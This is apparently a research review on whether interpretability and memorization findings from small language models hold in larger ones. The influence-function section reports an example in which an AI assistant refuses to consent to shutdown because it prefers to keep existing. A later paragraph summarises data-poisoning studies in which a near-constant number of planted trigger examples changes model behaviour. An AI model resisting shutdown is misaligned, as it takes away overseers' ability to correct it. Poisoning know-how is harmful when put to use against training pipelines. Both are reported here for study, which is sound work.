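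Real text rarely meets such a strict condition, so Jiang and colleagues add a second argument, for a simplified version of training that holds the context vectors fixed. There, gradient descent (the standard training algorithm) gradually aligns all the differences for a concept, whether or not the odds match. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, proves a related result for linear models, where gradient descent makes the differences between token scores equal the log-odds in the data. Neither proof depends on a particular architecture. Jiang and colleagues also confirmed some of their predictions in LLaMA-2, an open-weight model from Meta.

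As Merullo and colleagues point out, a general tendency towards linearity doesn't explain why some relations become linear and others do not. Jiang and colleagues' main proofs assume yes-or-no concepts and training data that contain every combination of them. The relation between a star and its constellation violates both assumptions, since there are dozens of possible answers and most stars are rarely mentioned. The theory doesn't cover this relation, so the relation can't refute it, but the theory also doesn't cover many of the facts for which a frequency threshold would be useful.

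Statistical theories also raise the question of whether a threshold should be a raw count or a share of the training text. PMI and log-odds are ratios, so a longer corpus with the same mixture of text should not change the shape a model learns. But Merullo and colleagues' checkpoints suggest that raw counts matter too. Roughly the same number of co-occurrences was enough after 41 billion tokens as after 2 trillion, even though that number was about fifty times as large a share of the text at 41 billion. Perhaps the ratios determine which shape a model will learn given enough examples, and the count determines whether it has seen enough.

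### The convergence hypothesis and its critics

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as models grow, they approach a shared statistical model of the reality behind their data. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Text and images are like those shadows, and different kinds of model should come to represent the underlying reality in similar ways.

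Huh and colleagues compared pairs of models by giving both the same items and listing each item's nearest neighbours in each model's space. If seven of the ten neighbours of "France" were the same in both, that item would score 0.7. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on a broad set of tasks resembled one another more than the weak ones did. Better language models also agreed more closely with vision models on Wikipedia images and their captions. The researchers offer three reasons: fewer representations can serve many tasks than a few, a larger model is more likely to be able to reach a good representation, and deep networks favour simple solutions, more strongly as they grow.

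Some of the apparent convergence came from the measurements. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models can get higher similarity scores by chance. After they corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from shuffled data, the trend with size largely disappeared for measures that compare whole spaces, but survived for measures based on nearest neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that these two kinds of measure also compare different things, and separates agreement about which items are related from agreement about how far apart they are. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), the link between better performance and greater similarity appears only with the nearest-neighbour measure, and researchers still disagree about what models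 are supposed to be converging on.

Convergence research has mostly measured whether models agree on neighbours and distances, while the frequency threshold that Merullo and colleagues found concerns whether a model represents a relation as a linear map. Agreement on neighbours is therefore not enough to show that their finding holds in a larger model. Two models can both place France near Spain and Italy while only one of them has a single linear map from countries to capitals. Disagreement about distances doesn't rule out such a map either, because stretching a space along one axis changes the distances between points, but any linear map within it still exists in adjusted form.

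Huh and colleagues describe the endpoint of convergence as a space whose inner products match the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of events in the world. Two philosophical papers criticize this idea. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models' embeddings align, but argues that representations cannot converge to a probability distribution over events, because such a distribution is not a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations alone cannot settle what an internal state represents, because if two things always occur together, a state that tracks one also tracks the other.

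### Would convergence erase the imprint of a corpus?

Karkada and colleagues apply PMI to words in a corpus, while Huh and colleagues apply it to events in the world. The two theories make different predictions where text covers the world unevenly. Wikipedia has so many articles about the two world wars that the embeddings for those years bend away from the smooth curve. A corpus with less military history would presumably produce a smaller bend. If large models converge on a representation of the world itself, such differences should shrink as models grow, and corpus counts should predict less about the models' representations.

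Large models might also become alike because their developers collect similar web text. Convergence would then preserve the data's imprint on their representations, and a public proxy corpus would be a better guide to a frontier model than to a small one. Similarity scores cannot be used to distinguish the two cases, because they rise in both.

Huh and colleagues collect mixed evidence on whether different training data leads to different representations. In one older experiment, researchers joined part of a vision model trained on photographs of objects to part of another trained on photographs of places, with only a simple learned layer in between. The combination still worked well, so the different data had produced compatible representations. But vision models trained with captions became less aligned with language models after further training on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs,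 so training on narrower data did change their representations.

Neither result involves rare facts, where the effects of a particular corpus seem most likely to last. Every large corpus has plenty of text about France, but what a model learns about an obscure star may depend on a few pages that one developer collected and another filtered out. Two models could agree on almost everything in a set of Wikipedia captions and still differ on thousands of rare facts.

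| Theory | What should hold in larger models | What should change | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition (Smith and colleagues, Liu and colleagues) | More frequent concepts are easier to retrieve | Thresholds fall as effective dimensions increase | Thresholds stay level or rise in wider models trained on the same data |
| Co-occurrence geometry (Karkada and colleagues) | Months form a circle, years a curve and places a map | Finer detail appears | A large model arranges the months differently although its text has the same seasonal pattern |
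| Log-odds and gradient descent (Jiang and colleagues) | Concepts keep linear directions | Nothing that depends on size alone | Common, well-learned concepts lose their linear directions as models grow |
| Convergence (Huh and colleagues) | Related items stay close together | Differences between models trained on different corpora shrink | After correction for chance, large models trained on different corpora are no more alike than small ones |

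## Findings that changed, and findings that held, as models grew

Theories based on superposition and theories based on the statistics of text make different predictions about larger models, and the direct way to test them is to repeat one measurement at several model sizes. The evidence on frequency thresholds still comes mainly from the three small models that Merullo and colleagues studied. Other researchers have compared model sizes on related questions, such as which training passages affect an answer and how clearly a model represents truth or grammar. Their findings changed most with size for abstract requests and long conversations. The effect of training data on a model's average error changed much less, although it was less stable on questions of fact.

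### From shared words to shared themes

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, traced answers back to training passages in four research models at Anthropic, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. They wanted to know how much more likely an answer would become if the training data held one more copy of a given passage. Retraining a model for every passage would cost far too much, so they estimated the change from the finished model with an influence function:

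influence of *z* ≈ −∇*f*ᵀ (*G* + λ*I*)⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here *f* is the log-probability of the answer, and ∇*f* lists how much *f* changes when each parameter changes slightly. ∇*L*(*z*) is the same kind of list for the model's error on passage *z*. A passage has positive influence if changing the parameters to reduce the error on it would also make the answer more likely. The matrix *G* discounts parameter changes that would disturb the model's predictions on other training text, and λ*I* (a constant times the identity matrix) keeps the calculation stable. For 52 billion parameters, *G* would have more than 10²¹ entries, so Grosse and colleagues treated each layer separately and approximated its part of *G* using much smaller matrices.

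In one example, a user tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks it to consent to being shut down. The assistant refuses, saying it would prefer to continue existing. In the 810-million-parameter model, the 20 most influential passages all shared short strings of words with this exchange but had little to do with its meaning. One concerned an Israeli coalition government that had "no right to continue existing". In the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage came from a science-fiction story in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay. Another passage described a man close to dying of thirst in a desert.

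Arithmetic showed a similar change. For a word problem about selling clips, one of the passages that influenced the smallest model was a legal text about the clips that hold up a lift. For the largest model, one of the passages ranked highly for influence contained a calculation of the average number of friends in a group of four girls.

Grosse and colleagues also translated two requests into Korean and Turkish and checked whether the English passages with the most influence on the originals also influenced the translated requests. In the smallest model, they had almost no influence. Their influence grew with each increase in model size, which fits Anthropic's later reports of features shared across languages in Claude.

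The kinds of passages that most influenced simple facts changed much less with model size. For the statement that inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index, the influential passages for both the smallest and largest models included some that mentioned the index as a measure of inflation. Across all four sizes, the 100 most influential passages for a simple fact often contained the information needed to complete it. This result, the study's closest to the France and Paris example, suggests that a 52-billion-parameter model still learns such facts largely from text that states them.

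However, a passage had significant influence only when the words related to the prompt came *before* the words related to the answer. "Paris is the capital of France" might therefore do little to help a model complete "The capital of France is". Merullo and colleagues' co-occurrence counts ignore order, so they may include many sentences that do little to help a model learn the fact in the direction tested.

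Influence functions have several weaknesses as evidence about frontier models. They approximate the effect of small adjustments to a finished model and may miss larger reorganisations during training. Grosse and colleagues searched only part of the training text and studied models before post-training, although many of the answers came from a larger, post-trained assistant. They also left out the attention layers, which move information between tokens. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) gives some support for this omission, because attention parameters accounted for only 14.5% of the influence in a test model. But the layers studied in that model had only about 1.6 million parameters, so applying the figure to a 52-billion-parameter model also means extrapolating from small to large.

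The measuring method and the broad result for simple facts both held at all four model sizes. But someone who had studied only the smallest model's answers to abstract requests would have concluded that models mostly match words, which was wrong for the largest model.

### Representations of truth in a long conversation

Results can also differ between models that are closer in size. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a direction that separates true answers from false ones keeps its meaning as a conversation goes on. They used the 4, 12 and 27 billion parameter versions of Gemma 3, the company's family of open-weight models.

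They began with basic yes-or-no factual questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. They gave the model each question twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No", and recorded its activations at the answer. They then trained a simple classifier to find a direction in those activations along which true answers scored higher than false ones. Some of the training examples followed an instruction to answer everything with the opposite of the truth, so that the direction would track truth rather than whatever answer the situation called for.

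Next they replayed a conversation to the model and asked further questions at different points in it. Let φ(*q*, *a*) be the classifier's score for answer *a* to question *q*. The margin is

Σ [φ(*q*, true answer) − φ(*q*, false answer)]

summed over the questions. It is positive when the direction still separates true from false correctly, and negative when the two have changed places.

One conversation was about whether the model is conscious. In another, the model's role was to explain the spiritual power of chakras and eventually to describe itself as a god. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the margin stayed positive for general science questions throughout both conversations but became negative for questions on the conversation's topic. The model's accuracy in answering the chakra questions also fell, from 77.8% with no prior conversation to zero at the end.

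The 12-billion-parameter model showed a somewhat weaker version of the same reversal, and the 4-billion-parameter model showed little reliable change. Lampinen and colleagues could not tell whether size itself caused this difference or whether the smallest model was worse at using a long context. They also compared the models on only two conversations, and Google has not released Gemma's training data, so outsiders could not check for differences in the text.

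Fitting a classifier to activations worked at every model size, but a test of the 4-billion-parameter model would have suggested that the direction was safe to use throughout a conversation. This is a problem for any small-model finding based on short prompts, including Merullo and colleagues' linear maps. Testing a small model is a poor way to learn whether a map from countries to capitals that works in a one-line prompt still works after fifty pages of dialogue.

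The type of context also mattered. The 27-billion-parameter model's representations hardly changed after a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. Lampinen and colleagues think the model adapts to the role it is playing while its underlying knowledge stays the same. If so, the maps for ordinary facts might hold through most conversations, as they did for the general science questions.

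### The effect of training data

Developers often try out a new dataset on a small model before spending money on a large one. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested whether this is reliable. They trained models of several sizes on each of ten datasets, six from single sources such as Wikipedia and four chosen by selection methods, and compared the models' errors on six sets of test text. A small model is a good guide if the datasets that lower its error also lower a larger model's error.

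Datasets generally ranked much the same whether they were tested on a model with 57 million parameters or one with 760 million, though the smaller model took 175 times less computing to train. This was true even for tests on which the small models did no better than guessing, so a small model that fails a test can still give useful information about the effect of data. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, the small models' answers were useless, but the probabilities behind those answers still shifted with the training data in much the same way as the larger model's.

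Agreement was weaker on SQuAD, which asks questions about a given passage, and on TriviaQA, which asks about general knowledge. It was poor on both with the smallest models, which had 40 million parameters. Results on single questions were also less predictable than averages. The 57-million-parameter model tracked the larger one well on most HellaSwag items, but not on many SQuAD items. The weaker agreement on TriviaQA is a problem for studying the frequency of individual facts, because TriviaQA is the most similar of these tests to recalling a capital city.

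Khaddaj and colleagues also used image classifiers of different sizes to estimate how much each training image affected the largest classifier's predictions. They scored the estimates on a scale where 1 is perfect. On ImageNet, estimates from the largest classifier scored 0.21, and estimates from classifiers a thousand times smaller scored 0.19. The small classifiers were almost as accurate as the largest one, but even its estimates were not very accurate.

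These results support the claim that the direction of an effect transfers. They are much weaker evidence about frontier models than the study's title might suggest, because the "large" language model has 760 million parameters, roughly a ninth as many as OLMo-7B. The correlations also rest on ten datasets, enough to show broad agreement but not to establish a formula.

### Three phases of pretraining

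A different kind of regularity appears when researchers follow one model through training. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured how many dimensions a model effectively uses. They recorded its final-layer activations for thousands of pieces of text and worked out the share of the total variation, *p*ᵢ, that lay along each of the main directions. The effective number of dimensions is

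exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

If the variation is spread evenly over 100 directions, this gives 100. If it all lies along one direction, it gives 1.

The number fell sharply at the start of training, then grew two to three times larger, then fell again more slowly. As it grew, the models' predictions increasingly matched the frequencies of short phrases in the training text, and the match was closest near the end of the growth. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA came during the final decline. The same three phases appeared in Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters and in OLMo 2 models with one and seven billion. The Pythia models share their training data, so their agreement is good evidence that size alone does not remove the pattern. The OLMo 2 results show that the pattern also occurs with a second corpus.

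Li and colleagues reproduced the phases in a very simple network, but only when some tokens were much more frequent than others and the network had fewer dimensions than tokens. The final contraction disappeared when they made all the tokens equally frequent or gave the network at least as many dimensions as tokens. Frontier models meet both conditions, which is some reason to expect the same phases in them. In the simple network, frequent tokens separated first and rare ones later. This fits Merullo and colleagues' finding that relations with high counts had good linear maps by the first checkpoint.

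The agreement becomes less clear late in training. The seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, trained on about 4 trillion tokens, showed signs of a further expansion and contraction. Models trained on 15 or 20 trillion tokens may have more phases than the three seen in Pythia, and a match in the order of the phases does not predict when each begins. Li and colleagues' evidence is also mostly correlational and comes from English-language models of at most 12 billion parameters. (Post-training changes the geometry again.)

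### Grammar in 25 models

Some findings grow gradually stronger as models grow, rather than holding steady or reversing. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, looked for a direction that separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones in 25 models, from a 14-million-parameter Pythia model to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

They built a very simple probe by subtracting the average activation vector for ungrammatical sentences from the average for grammatical ones and using the difference as the direction. They fitted it on examples from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, then tested it on 67 datasets covering other points of English grammar, such as "these dogs like to jump" versus "these dogs likes to jump". They counted a probe as successful on a dataset if it beat probes fitted to shuffled labels by at least five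 percentage points.

The probe succeeded on 9 of the 67 datasets (13.4%) in the smallest Pythia model and on 63 (94.0%) in the largest Qwen3 model. In all the other models, it succeeded on at least 27. However, a probe did not have to be very accurate to count as successful. In five of the strongest models, the successful English probes were right about two-thirds of the time on average, compared with half for guessing.

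The number of parameters was the best predictor of success. In a second experiment, it explained 51.5% to 59.0% of the variation between models, depending on where in the sentence Li and Kim measured. However, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model scored highest in that experiment, above the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3. Model families differ in their training text as well as in size, so some of the apparent effect of size could come from data.

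Transfer between languages also depends on more than model size. Grosse and colleagues found that it grew with size within one group of models, but a smaller model from one family can do better than a larger one from another. When Li and Kim applied probes fitted on English to languages such as Russian and Chinese, the probes lost little performance on the Llama models, even the one with three billion parameters. They lost a great deal on Qwen3 with four billion parameters and the older OLMo with seven billion.

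The relation between what a model represents and what it outputs also changed. Li and Kim compared how well the probe's scores and the probabilities the model assigned to sentences identified the grammatical sentence in a pair. Across models, the probe ranged from 13.4 percentage points worse than the probabilities to 6.9 points better, and it did better in larger models. Outsiders can get at most the probabilities from a closed model. Judging by this trend, they may miss more of what a large model represents than of what a small one does.

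Success rises roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count, which is the closest any of these studies comes to a formula that might transfer with new constants. But the measure cannot rise much above 94%, so researchers would learn little from larger models about whether the formula still holds. To find out, they would need a harder grammar test or a measure without a ceiling.

### Counts or shares of the corpus

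A longer corpus lifts more facts past a frequency threshold only if the threshold is a count rather than a share of the text. Merullo and colleagues' checkpoints suggest that it is a count, at least within one model. Data-poisoning experiments, in which researchers plant harmful examples in the training text, also suggest a count. In models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, a nearly constant number of planted examples was enough to change behaviour. This result is also the best support for the strongest kind of transfer, in which the same number holds at every size. However, planted examples usually contain an unusual trigger phrase with few competing associations in the rest of the corpus. "Paris" has many, including fashion, Texas and the Olympics, and their counts also grow in a longer corpus.

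Khaddaj and colleagues did not set out to answer this question, but their design bears on it. They trained each model on an amount of text proportional to its parameters, so the 760-million-parameter model saw about 13 times as much as the 57-million-parameter one. Each dataset's mixture stayed roughly the same at both sizes while the counts rose thirteenfold, and the ranking of the datasets mostly held. Shares therefore seem to be enough for ranking datasets. This is compatible with a threshold based on counts, because multiplying every count by 13 leaves their order unchanged.

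A proxy corpus can at best give an estimate of a fact's share of the training data. Turning that share into a count requires knowing the length of the undisclosed corpus and how many times the developer repeated parts of it. For gpt-oss, OpenAI's "trillions" of tokens could mean 3 trillion or 30 trillion, which would change the estimated count tenfold. Rankings of facts do not depend on the corpus length, so a proxy corpus is safer to use for rankings than for count thresholds.

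A larger model might also need fewer examples of a fact, as the superposition argument predicts, while training on more text. Either change would move more facts above the threshold, so researchers could not separate their effects by comparing two finished models. They would have to compare models of different sizes trained on the same text, then compare checkpoints of one model as it trains on more text.

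### Architecture instead of size

Even two models with the same number of parameters can organise a computation differently. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) argues that how widely a model spreads a task over its parts depends more on the design of its attention layers than on its size. Attention layers contain many heads, each of which selects earlier tokens and copies information from them. In Pythia, every head has its own keys and values, the vectors used for matching and copying. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, groups of heads share keys and values to save memory, which is called grouped-query attention.

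Venkatesh took three models from each family and removed attention heads one at a time, starting with the most important, until performance on a task dropped by 80%. One task was recalling simple facts, such as the capital of France. The results below are for facts that every model in a family answered correctly.

| Model | Parameters | Heads removed for an 80% drop |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 160 million | 135 |
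| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 50 |
| Pythia | 6.9 billion | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 1 |

The concentration of recall differs far more between the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families than it does with size within either family. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the families differ even when Pythia's 1.4-billion-parameter model is compared with Qwen2.5's 1.5-billion-parameter model. A researcher who compared only the smallest Pythia model with the largest Qwen2.5 model might have concluded that recall becomes concentrated as models grow.

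Attention design may not be the cause, however, because the two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, as Venkatesh acknowledges. The prompts differed too, since the Pythia models completed sentences while the Qwen2.5 models answered questions. And removing a shared set of values in the largest Qwen2.5 model disrupts seven heads at once, which makes it a bigger intervention than one removal in Pythia. That would not account for a gap of 93 to 1, but it makes the numbers hard to compare directly.

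For the smallest Qwen2.5 model, the paper's results table reports one removal, as above, but the text gives eight. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the critical head is in the first layer. Damage there could disrupt the processing of almost any sentence, so the drop in accuracy may not mean that the models store their facts there.

Venkatesh's Pythia results show that comparing model sizes can mislead, even within one family. When each model was tested on all the facts it could answer, the number of removals fell from 135 to 36 to 4 as the models grew. On the 84 facts that all three models could answer, it fell from 135 to 50, then rose to 93. Larger models answer more facts, including rarer and harder ones, so testing each model on a different set of facts can produce a trend that disappears when the set is the same. A frequency threshold could appear to change with model size for the same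 reason if researchers fitted linear maps only to facts that each model answered correctly.

### How large the comparisons go

| Study | Largest model compared | Training text | What transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | 52 billion | Private | The method; for simple facts, the broad result too |
| Lampinen and colleagues | 27 billion | Private | The method |
| Li and Kim | 14 billion | Public for Pythia and OLMo | The direction of the effect, with a rough trend by size |
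| Li and colleagues | 12 billion | Public | The order of the phases |
| Venkatesh | 7 billion | Public for Pythia | The method |
| Khaddaj and colleagues | 760 million | Sources such as Wikipedia | The direction of the effect, less reliably for questions of fact |

The comparisons with a public corpus go up to 13 billion parameters, the size of the largest OLMo 2 model that Li and Kim tested. Researchers studying larger models have either had private access to the training data, as at Anthropic, or worked without it. Venkatesh cites one study of circuits in DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, in which the standard techniques still worked but the researchers only partly understood the components they found. Comparisons with known training data are even rarer above 70 billion parameters. K2-Horizon's largest model, at 375 billion parameters, makes one possible for pretraining, but it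 would not isolate the effect of size.

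## Why small models do not predict which text larger models memorize

Khaddaj and colleagues found that small models predicted a larger model's average results better than its results on single questions. Researchers can test many more individual cases by studying memorization, because they can take any passage of training text and check whether a small model and a large one both continue it word for word. Biderman and colleagues made this comparison across the Pythia models, which share their training data. When a small model had memorized a passage, the largest model nearly always had too. But the largest model had also memorized a lot of text that the small models could not reproduce.

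### Seven small models as predictors of Pythia-12B

Biderman and colleagues gave the model the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and had it generate the next 32, always taking the most probable token. They counted a sequence as memorized if all 32 generated tokens matched the training text. By this definition, Pythia-12B memorized 1.62% of its training sequences, or about 2.4 million out of 146 million.

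A smaller model can then serve as a predictor. If it has memorized a sequence, the prediction is that Pythia-12B has too. Two numbers describe how well this works:

precision = sequences both models memorized / sequences the small model memorized

recall = sequences both models memorized / sequences Pythia-12B memorized

The last two columns of this table assume, for round numbers, that Pythia-12B memorized exactly one million sequences.

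| Small model (parameters) | Precision | Recall | Small model's total | Missed by the small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.956 | 0.197 | 206,000 | 803,000 |
| 160 million | 0.948 | 0.289 | 305,000 | 711,000 |
| 410 million | 0.940 | 0.401 | 427,000 | 599,000 |
| 1 billion | 0.931 | 0.512 | 550,000 | 488,000 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.926 | 0.554 | 598,000 | 446,000 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.909 | 0.658 | 724,000 | 342,000 |
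| 6.9 billion | 0.884 | 0.795 | 899,000 | 205,000 |

A recall of 0.197 means that the 70-million-parameter model also memorized 197,000 of the million sequences and missed the other 803,000. Those 197,000 make up 95.6% of everything it memorized, so it memorized about 206,000 sequences in total (197,000 / 0.956).

A random training sequence has a 1.62% chance of being among those that Pythia-12B memorized. If the 70-million-parameter model memorized the sequence, the chance rises to 95.6%. If it did not, the chance falls only to about 1.3%. Memorization by the small model is therefore strong evidence that the large model memorized the sequence too, but its absence is almost no evidence that the large model did not. A developer who wants to know that a large model will not memorize someone's medical records needs the second kind of evidence, and Biderman and colleagues advise against using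 small models for that purpose.

The pattern held in two checks. When the researchers required 64 matching tokens instead of 32, the smallest model's recall fell to 0.140. In a second set of Pythia models, which EleutherAI trained on a copy of the Pile with duplicates removed, the smallest model's recall was 0.218.

### What the larger models add

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) compared GPT-Neo models from 125 million to 6 billion parameters and found that most of the text that every model had memorized was code or heavily copied material such as open-source licences.

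One passage that only the largest model reproduced was a list of quotations. The prompt ended partway through a saying, at "A new idea is first". The six-billion-parameter model finished the saying and credited William James, as in the training text. The 2.7-billion-parameter model got the next eight words right, then changed the ending and credited George Bernard Shaw. The 1.3-billion-parameter model produced an unrelated saying and credited Thomas Paine. Both smaller models score zero under the strict definition, although the 2.7-billion-parameter model had clearly learned part of the passage.

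Memorized text can be divided further by how a model might come to reproduce it. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, use three categories:

- *Recited* text occurs at least six times in the training data, like a software licence or a Bible verse.
- *Reconstructed* text follows a simple pattern, such as a repeated phrase or a rising series of numbers, so a model can complete it without having stored it.
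- *Recollected* text is everything else, which the model reproduces after only a few exposures.

All three kinds of memorization grew with model size in the deduplicated Pythia models. Recollection grew fastest, from 4.49% of the smallest model's memorized text to 11.34% of the largest model's. Reconstruction's share barely grew, apparently because even the smallest model could already continue simple patterns.

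Combining these shares with the same models' precision and recall gives a rough idea of what the smallest model missed. Pythia-12B memorized about 4.4 times as many sequences as the smallest model, and about 11 times as many recollected ones. But recollected text can make up at most 15% of the missed sequences, because there is so little of it in total. Most of the text the smallest model missed was repeated text that it had plenty of chances to learn.

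In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) suggest why repetition might not be enough for a small model to memorize a passage. They estimated how each training update changes a Pythia model's error on a given passage. Training on other text kept partly undoing what the model had learned about recited passages, so the model needed further copies to relearn them. This affected recollected passages much less. The effect was also weaker in larger models, which might therefore retain a passage after fewer copies. But they had to simulate the updates at saved checkpoints, and they studied models only up to 6.9 billion parameters.

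### How much of the mismatch is chance

Two models of the same size would not memorize exactly the same text either. Some of the mismatch between a small model and Pythia-12B could therefore have nothing to do with size. The table allows a partial separation, because the number of missed sequences is the sum of two parts:

missed = (Pythia-12B's total − small model's total) + sequences only the small model memorized

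For the 70-million-parameter model, 794,000 of the mismatches occur because it memorizes less text than the larger model, and 9,000 because the two models memorize different text. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the split is nearly even, at about 101,000 and 104,000.

Pythia-12B memorizes more sequences because it is larger, but its size may not determine which additional ones it memorizes. A second training run might add a different 794,000. Training the model again with a new seed (the number that sets the random starting weights and the order of the data) and counting how many of the million sequences it memorizes again would test this directly.

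van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, provide repeated runs, though only of small models. They trained five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds, but the runs often disagreed on individual questions. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, they scored about 0.5.

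Van der Wal and colleagues did not measure memorization. Changing the seed also changed how documents were joined into training sequences, so lists of memorized sequences from different runs could not be compared sequence by sequence. Researchers could avoid this problem by prompting all fifty models with the same passages.

*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) provides more direct evidence. It removed memorized sequences from the training text and trained several new models on the rest. Each new model could still complete some of the removed sequences. The number was fairly stable from run to run, but the models often completed different sequences, apart from a core that kept recurring. Because these models had not trained on the exact sequences, the overlap between runs may differ from the overlap for ordinary memorized text.

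Chance may also affect which passages a larger model memorizes. In *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2024) sorted passages into five bands by how many tokens a model reproduced correctly. Over 90% of passages in the top band stayed there when tested on a larger Pythia model. A few dropped to a low band, which they take as a sign that models memorize some passages at random.

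Whether a sequence counts as memorized can change when the same model is tested again. Eichin and colleagues retested sequences from Biderman and colleagues' published lists on the same finished models, and 10% to 20% no longer counted as memorized. They suspect the cause is small numerical differences between computers, which can change the choice between two almost equally probable tokens. If so, the 6.9-billion-parameter model's recall of 0.795 is not much worse than what testing Pythia-12B twice on different machines would give. The comparison is rough because Eichin and colleagues sampled only 64 memorized sequences per model and left out code.

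Chance and measurement error might therefore explain much of the mismatch between models of similar size, but they cannot explain why a model with 70 million parameters misses four-fifths of the text that a larger model memorizes.

### Forecasting from early in training

Biderman and colleagues also tested partly trained copies of the large model as predictors. These seem likely to predict better than a small model because they have the same size, starting weights and data order as the finished model. The table compares predictors by how much computing they use relative to the full training of Pythia-12B, assuming that computing is proportional to parameters multiplied by the amount of training text.

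| Predictor | Share of Pythia-12B's computing | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Finished 1.4-billion-parameter model | 12% | 0.554 |
| Pythia-12B, 16% through training | 16% | 0.500 |
| Finished 2.8-billion-parameter model | 23% | 0.658 |
| Pythia-12B, 30% through training | 30% | 0.575 |
| Finished 6.9-billion-parameter model | 58% | 0.795 |
| Pythia-12B, 58% through training | 58% | 0.711 |

At each cost, the finished smaller model has higher recall than the larger model's checkpoints. The checkpoints reach a recall of 0.916 only when training is 86% complete, after most of the money has been spent. An earlier draft of the paper reported much higher recall for the checkpoints because of a coding error. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) still cites the work as showing that checkpoints predict memorization better than finished smaller models do. The corrected figures support that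 claim only for checkpoints from roughly the last 30% of training.

About 8% of the sequences that Pythia-12B had memorized when training was 16% complete were no longer memorized at the end. Even a checkpoint of the same model therefore has a precision of only about 0.92, so a small model's precision of 0.88 to 0.96 is about as good as anyone could expect.

Eichin and colleagues' newer method uses more information than whether a checkpoint can already reproduce a passage. It combines the model's error on the passage with other measures, such as how sensitive that error is to changes in the weights and whether updates from other text tend to raise it. For the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, 7% of the way through training, the method correctly predicted whether the model would have memorized a passage by the end for 90.6% of passages, compared with 84.4% using error alone. The advantage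 was larger for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, at 88.3% compared with 77.3%.

Those figures come from 128 passages, half of them memorized, so guessing would score 50%. Memorized passages are rare in real training data. If 1.62% of passages were memorized, and the method correctly classified 90% of the memorized passages and 90% of the rest, only about one in eight of the passages it flagged would be memorized. The method also needs checkpoints and samples of the training text, so it cannot be used on closed models, and computing the measures for a whole corpus is not feasible.

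### Controlled tests with Hubble

Repeated text differs from other text in ways that can distort these comparisons. Carlini and colleagues found that one family of models was better at reproducing sequences that occurred about 140 times than those that occurred 159 to 196 times. The less frequent group consisted mainly of blank space, which is easy to predict.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, avoided this problem by randomly choosing which passages to repeat. They inserted book extracts, biographies and test questions into the training text between 0 and 256 times, then trained models with one and eight billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. Memorization depended on how often a passage appeared relative to the size of the corpus. Models were more likely to memorize a password that appeared once if they were trained on the smaller corpus.

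This differs from the frequency thresholds for facts, which seemed to depend on raw counts. Eichin and colleagues' account of forgetting may explain why. In a corpus five times as long, the model trains on five times as much other text between copies of a passage, so it has more opportunity to forget the exact wording. It can still retain a fact from the passage because other sentences also state that fact. Whatever the reason, a frontier model's size increases memorization while the length of its corpus reduces it, so the growth seen in Pythia, where every model trained on the same amount of text, can't simply be extended to frontier models.

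Timing also mattered in Hubble, where models could forget passages that appeared only early in training. By contrast, *Pythia* (2023) reports that memorized sequences were spread evenly through the training order. The two results are compatible if most of Pythia's memorized text recurs throughout the corpus, because the position of any one copy would then matter little.

### Books in models with 70 billion parameters

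Measurements of memorized books extend the comparison to larger open-weight models. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of pirated books that several developers used for training. They moved through each book in small steps and calculated the probability that a model, given 50 tokens, would continue with exactly the next 50. This is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

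*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

They counted a passage as memorized if *p* was at least 0.1%. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because a model that gave every correct token a 90% probability would reach only about 0.5%. In books published after the models were trained, only copyright notices and popular quotations exceeded the threshold.

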